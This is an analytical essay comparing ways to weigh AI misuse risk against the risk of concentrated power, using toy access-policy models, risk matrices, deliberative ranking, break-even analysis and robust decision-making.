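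Intelligent opponents add to the difficulty. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker looks for the weakest target, so a fixed probability for each target will be wrong as soon as defences change. The National Research Council recommended models in which attackers respond to what defenders do. Models of concentrated control need the same feature, since a chief executive who plans to seize power can find out what the auditors test for.

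Weak evidence can also make a risk look larger. Suppose good data show that the chance of an attack is between 0.5% and 2%, while the chance of a seizure could be from 0.1% to 30%. If the true value is equally likely to fall in any part of each range on a logarithmic scale, the medians are 1% and 1.7%. Expected loss is calculated from the means, which are 1.1% and 5.2%, so a seizure would look nearly five times as likely as an attack, mostly because analysts know so little about the chance of a seizure.

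The opposite mistake is to count only risks that someone has measured, a habit that also shapes company rules. Where measurements are missing, surveys offer opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that its percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". These percentages can still be useful, but they don't make an argument about coups as well supported as a laboratory result.

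### Overlapping categories

Power seizure is both a form of misuse and a form of concentrated control, so the comparison depends on which category an analyst puts it in. Suppose there is a 2% chance that outsiders cause a catastrophic attack, a 1% chance that someone inside a company or government seizes power, and a 3% chance that power concentrates gradually, and that only one of these can happen.

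If the seizure counts as misuse, both risks are 3%. If it counts as concentrated control, the risk of concentrated control is 4% and the risk of misuse is 2%. If it counts as both, the two risks add up to 7%, although the chance of any catastrophe is 6%.

Published categories differ even more. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses "misuse" for any existential risk that comes from human decisions about AI rather than from an AI system acting against its operators. That includes global totalitarianism and a company with an unchallengeable monopoly. Martin puts wars that AI causes or worsens in a separate category and considers it the biggest threat. A comparison limited to attacks and concentrated control could leave out such a war.

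The simplest remedy is to estimate outsider attacks, power seizure and gradual concentration separately, and combine them only when a decision requires it. Separate estimates would also have made the Delphi results on power centralisation easier to interpret.

### Risks that cause each other

An attack may give a government a reason to take emergency powers and keep them, as Amodei and Barak fear. Martin describes surveillance that is "genuinely necessary" to stop rogue users of dangerous AI but later expands beyond that purpose. Officials will have a reason to renew their powers for as long as the threat lasts.

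This connection makes preventing attacks more valuable. Suppose the chance of a major attack over the next decade is 2%, and the chance of permanent emergency rule is 3% without an attack and 20% after one. The overall chance of emergency rule is then 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 3%, or 3.34%. Halving the chance of an attack lowers the chance of emergency rule to 3.17%, a drop of 0.17 percentage points. If permanent emergency rule is ten times as bad as an attack, that drop is worth 1.7 times as much as the one-point drop in the chance of an attack. Someone who cares mainly about concentrated control could therefore have a good reason to fund DNA screening.

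Concentration can also make attacks worse, because a system that everyone relies on becomes a single point of failure. In one of Martin's scenarios, state-backed hackers release a virus against one country's financial services. A flaw in a chip's design helps it spread around the world through AI systems with similar weaknesses, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services.

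Centralised systems can still be safer on average. Suppose ten hospital networks each have a 5% annual chance of a serious breach. If they all move to one well-defended cloud service, the chance falls to 1%, but a breach there stops all ten. The expected number of networks breached in a year falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If separate breaches are independent, the chance of losing all ten at once rises from about one in ten trillion to one in a hundred. Separate hospitals often run the same software, so the true starting chance is much higher. Still, the move prevents many small disasters but makes a very large one more likely. Closing all ten networks would do more than ten times the harm of closing one, because patients would have nowhere else to go.

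Most published estimates don't model either effect. Epidemic forecasts usually cover only the death toll, and coup forecasts rarely specify whether an attack came first.

### Measures that move both risks

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos lowered the risk of cyberattacks and gave a company and a government more control. Publishing a model's weights tends to raise that risk but leave companies and governments with less control. Martin thinks many of these risks call for "seemingly contradictory approaches", and gives terrorism and expanding surveillance as the example.

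Some measures affect both risks in the same direction. Better security at AI companies may reduce both. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, may increase both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment reduces the danger of an AI takeover but also gives terrorists and would-be dictators a tool that does what they want. They think some alignment approaches could avoid this trade-off in principle, and that the rest need to be combined with good governance and protection against misuse.

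Effects on a third danger can therefore matter as much as the balance between misuse and concentrated control. A company that compared only those two might reject alignment work for making both worse, and end up with an AI system that nobody could control.

### A model of access

An invented example shows how to weigh a measure with opposite effects. Suppose a government can choose among three policies for a powerful model. Under closed access, only the developer and a few agencies can use it. Under vetted access, approved organisations can too, as with Glasswing. Under open access, the developer publishes the weights. The chances of each catastrophe over the same ten years are as follows.

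| Policy | Misuse catastrophe | Concentration catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1% | 6% | $1 + 6r$ |
| Vetted | 2% | 4% | $2 + 4r$ |
| Open | 5% | 3% | $5 + 3r$ |

Here $r$ is the severity of a concentration catastrophe divided by the severity of a misuse catastrophe. The last column is in percentage points, with the severity of a misuse catastrophe set to 1.

Moving from closed to vetted access adds one percentage point of misuse risk and removes two points of concentration risk. The expected losses are equal when $1 + 6r = 2 + 4r$, or $r = 0.5$. Moving from vetted to open access adds three points of misuse risk and removes one point of concentration risk, and the expected losses are equal when $2 + 4r = 5 + 3r$, or $r = 3$. Closed access is best when $r$ is below 0.5, vetted access between 0.5 and 3, and open access above 3.

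People who debate only closed and open access would miss the best policy over much of this range. At $r = 4/3$, closed and open access each have an expected loss of 9, while vetted access has an expected loss of 7.3.

Someone who thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad doesn't need a precise value of $r$, because 1 is well inside the range for vetted access. The probabilities need more care, so each row of the next table changes one of them and leaves the others unchanged.

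| Changed assumption | Closed is best below | Open is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3 |
| Misuse under open access is 3%, not 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Misuse under vetted access is 3%, not 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Concentration under vetted access is 5%, not 4% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Concentration under open access is 3.9%, not 3% | 0.5 | 30 |

The last row changes a probability by less than one percentage point, but this makes the threshold for open access ten times as high. The probability could change this much if few organisations could afford the computers to run a published model. The case for vetted access also depends on its concentration risk. If that risk were above 5.25%, vetted access would not be the best policy at any value of $r$.

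The second row could describe the situation after defenders repair their software. At $r = 2$, vetted access is best under the original assumptions and open access is best after the repairs, so a government could change its policy without changing its values. New defences take much longer in biology, so the misuse figure there might stay at 5% or rise. The two fields may therefore need different policies even if $r$ is the same for both.

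The model leaves out the benefits of wider access and the links between the two risks. It also treats the three policies as equally easy to reverse, but nobody can take back published weights, so a close result is a reason to wait before releasing them.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations compare risks with a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. An analyst puts each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority. Matrices are quick to make and easy to explain, which is probably much of the reason they are popular.

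Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Each cell covers such a wide range that very different risks get the same rating. A matrix can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. In the Delphi study, "severe" physical harm runs from about 100 deaths to a million. Suppose a matrix used this category and had likelihood bands of 1% to 5% and 5% to 25%. It would rank a 6% chance of 200 deaths above a 4% chance of 900,000 deaths, because both are "severe" and the first is in the higher likelihood band. The expected loss is 12 deaths for the first risk and 36,000 for the second.

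Cox also found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics seem to fit that pattern fairly well. Cox also argues that a matrix can't guide how to divide a budget, because it leaves out what a measure would cost and how much it would achieve.

Scoring scenarios from 1 to 10, as Martin does for likelihood and for the chance of an existential catastrophe, has some of the same faults. Martin describes the scores as first intuitions for choosing what to study next, and a matrix is good enough for that purpose. It can separate a stolen laptop from a pandemic, but it can't show whether a pandemic is worse than a lasting dictatorship.

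### Deliberative ranking

Another approach is to let informed people discuss the risks without converting them all to one unit. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method in which experts first define the risks, choose the attributes that matter, and summarize each risk on a sheet with the same layout. Members of the public, or another group, use the sheets to rank the risks in a structured exercise. To test the method, its designers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

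Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the deliberative method with 218 risk managers in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*. Participants ranked the risks both by judging each one as a whole and through their separate attributes, and the two sets of rankings were reasonably consistent. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* later compared rankings of homeland security risks from this method with those from a national survey. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

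Sheets for the AI risks might list expected deaths, the worst plausible death toll, financial loss, the number of people who lose political rights, how long the harm lasts, and the quality of the evidence. A participant could then see that a coup in a country of 50 million people might kill few of them but take away everyone's vote for decades. The Delphi study also let people read one another's reasons, but it reduced all ten kinds of harm to five levels before anyone compared the risks.

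Deliberation won't produce missing evidence. If the sheet gives a 0.1% to 30% chance of a seizure of power, participants may spend the day arguing about that range. The method also produces only a ranking, which, as *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* notes, doesn't show how large the risks are. The top risk might be slightly worse than the second or a thousand times worse. Deliberation is still the best of these methods for finding out which danger people consider worse, because participants make the moral judgement openly instead of having it built into a scale that someone else designed.

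### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis asks how large an unknown benefit would have to be to justify a known cost. Sunstein's main example is a 2014 US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation still adopted the rule, partly because many of the victims are small children and the driver is sometimes their parent. The department only had to judge whether sparing parents that grief and the other unmeasured benefits were together worth the difference, so it didn't need to put a price on the grief itself.

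Analysts can do the same when they don't know how well a measure works. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, studied a rule on travel documents at US land borders. They estimated the annual loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, and calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced this loss by 7% to 13%. The required reduction would be 14% to 26% if the true loss was half as large, and 3.5% to 6.6% if it was twice as large.

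In the access model, the unknown is $r$. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, which may be enough to settle a decision. Anyone who thinks a concentration catastrophe is between one and two times as bad as a misuse catastrophe can choose vetted access without a more exact estimate. He also suggests looking at similar trade-offs people have already made. For example, a country that fights an invasion accepts many deaths to keep governing itself, though its people are also fighting for their homes and families. If neither approach works, an agency should state the conditions under which the measure would be justified.

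Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk will be any better at bounding it. Agencies failed to imagine attacks with passenger jets, or a tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns, before they happened. Borrowed values can be just as unreliable. An analysis of rules against prison rape valued one forcible rape at $310,000 to $480,000. Farber calculates that this implies someone would accept a yearly one-in-a-hundred chance of rape for about $4,000 in extra pay, a figure he sees no particular reason to trust.

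Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 90% chance that $r$ is 0.3 and a 10% chance that it is 20. Then $r$ is probably below the break-even point of 0.5, where closed access is better, but its average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.27, which favours vetted access. The average is the right guide if the panel knows how bad the attack would be and is unsure only how bad concentrated control would be. If it is unsure about the attack instead, the same odds favour closed access. The panel therefore has to say which severity it is unsure about, as well as how unsure it is.

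Despite these problems, break-even analysis is probably the most useful method for access decisions. It separates probabilities, which researchers can investigate, from a value judgement they can't make for everyone else.

### Robust decisions under deep uncertainty

The access model still requires seven numbers that nobody has. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls a situation deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. This fairly describes the disagreement between Amodei and Barak.

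In robust decision-making, analysts test policies in many possible futures by running a model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails and try to improve the policy. They prefer a policy that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is best in a single forecast.

One common measure is regret, which is a policy's loss minus the loss from the best available policy in the same future. The access model gives these regrets for three values of $r$.

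| Value of $r$ | Closed | Vetted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 11 | 2 | 3.4 |

Vetted access has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the cautious choice even though each of the other policies is best in one future. But open access becomes the cautious choice if the analysts add a future in which $r$ is above 6.4. If $r$ is 10, for example, the maximum regret of vetted access rises to 7. People who couldn't agree on probabilities may therefore have to argue about which futures are plausible enough to include.

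The method is more useful for designing a policy that can change. A government might begin with vetted access and agree in advance to widen it if hospitals repair most of their serious flaws within a month, or to add outside inspectors if one company gets a year ahead of its rivals. Such a policy depends less on the first forecast, but it requires the government to be willing to follow its own plan, which is a weakness if the government is the one gaining power.

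Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can also repair the conversation among experts, officials and the public. Their application to AI is still at an early stage. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes existing AI scenarios as much more illustrative than comprehensive. Barak's story about a terrorist attack that leads to a US–Chinese arms race is a good start for an exploratory model, but somebody would still have to vary each step and see which policies stop the sequence of events.

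### The next unit of effort

A funder with an extra million dollars needs to know how much that million would reduce each risk. To calculate this, the funder multiplies the fall in probability by the severity and divides by the cost. The funder doesn't need to know the total size of either risk.

Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* applies this kind of thinking to measures against a repeat of the 9/11 attacks. It examines a plan that would cut the US air marshal programme by 75%, to $300 million a year. The government would also double the $22 million budget of a programme for pilots who protect the flight deck, and spend $13.5 million a year on secondary barriers near cockpit doors. The cut would save $900 million a year, and the additions would cost less than $36 million. Officials can judge whether passengers would be as safe under this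 plan without first deciding whether hijacking is worse than influenza.

Neglected problems often look good in such calculations. Suppose two problems are equally serious, and each doubling of spending on either removes the same amount of risk. An extra million dollars would then do about 22 times as much good in a field that receives $4 million as in one that receives $100 million, which is the argument for funding work on concentrated control.

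That argument depends heavily on the assumption about doublings. Funders know that DNA companies can screen orders, and experts have estimated how much screening and model safeguards together would reduce the risk. Nobody has a comparable estimate for audits or whistleblower protection. The first million might therefore best be spent finding out whether auditors can detect a hidden loyalty, since the answer would show whether the next ten million is worth spending.

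Each method suits different questions:

| Method | Which danger is worse? | Where should the next effort go? | Does one measure worsen the other risk? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Only if the risks are far apart | No | No | A category for likelihood and one for severity |
| Deliberative ranking | Yes, but without sizes | No | No | Comparable descriptions of the risks, and people with time to discuss them |
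| Break-even analysis | Shows which value judgement would change the order | Yes, for a specific measure | Yes | All but one of the probabilities, costs and severities |
| Robust decision-making | Shows when the order changes | Yes, if costs are included | Yes | A model of how policies affect both risks, and a wide set of futures |
| Cost-effectiveness | No | Yes | Only if the analyst counts side effects | The cost, risk reduction and severity for each project |

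### Whether to rank the risks at all

The National Research Council advised Homeland Security not to combine all its risks on one scale, concluding that a single measure for terrorism and natural disasters was impractical and likely to be inaccurate or misleading. Pandemics and coups are at least as different as terrorism and hurricanes. A single ranking would also depend on the horizon, the place of power seizure and the value of $r$, and readers who saw only the final list wouldn't know which of these had determined the order. Officials might then neglect the lower-ranked risk even if it was cheaper to reduce.

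The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway. A foundation that gives $10 million to vaccine research can't give the same money to election security. A company must decide whether to publish its model, and if it does nothing, the model stays closed. Sunstein similarly argues that officials who refuse to put a value on dignity still assign one through the rules they adopt.

That reply is right about the need to choose, but a choice doesn't always reveal how someone ranks the risks. A foundation may fund vaccines because it knows how to make them, even though it believes dictatorship is the greater danger. A company that chooses vetted access under the original figures behaves as if $r$ is between 0.5 and 3. Another company might think $r$ is 10 and make the same choice because it expects open access to reduce concentration risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Outsiders can't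 infer either company's values from the decision alone.

The National Research Council was more optimistic about comparing a set of options on one scale than about comparing every risk. A developer could make such a comparison before a release and publish its probabilities for each access policy, the range of $r$ over which its choice is best, and the evidence that would change its mind. Security researchers could then dispute the misuse figures, and constitutional lawyers could dispute the concentration figures. Hospitals and foreign governments that had no say in who got Mythos first could object to the value of $r$.
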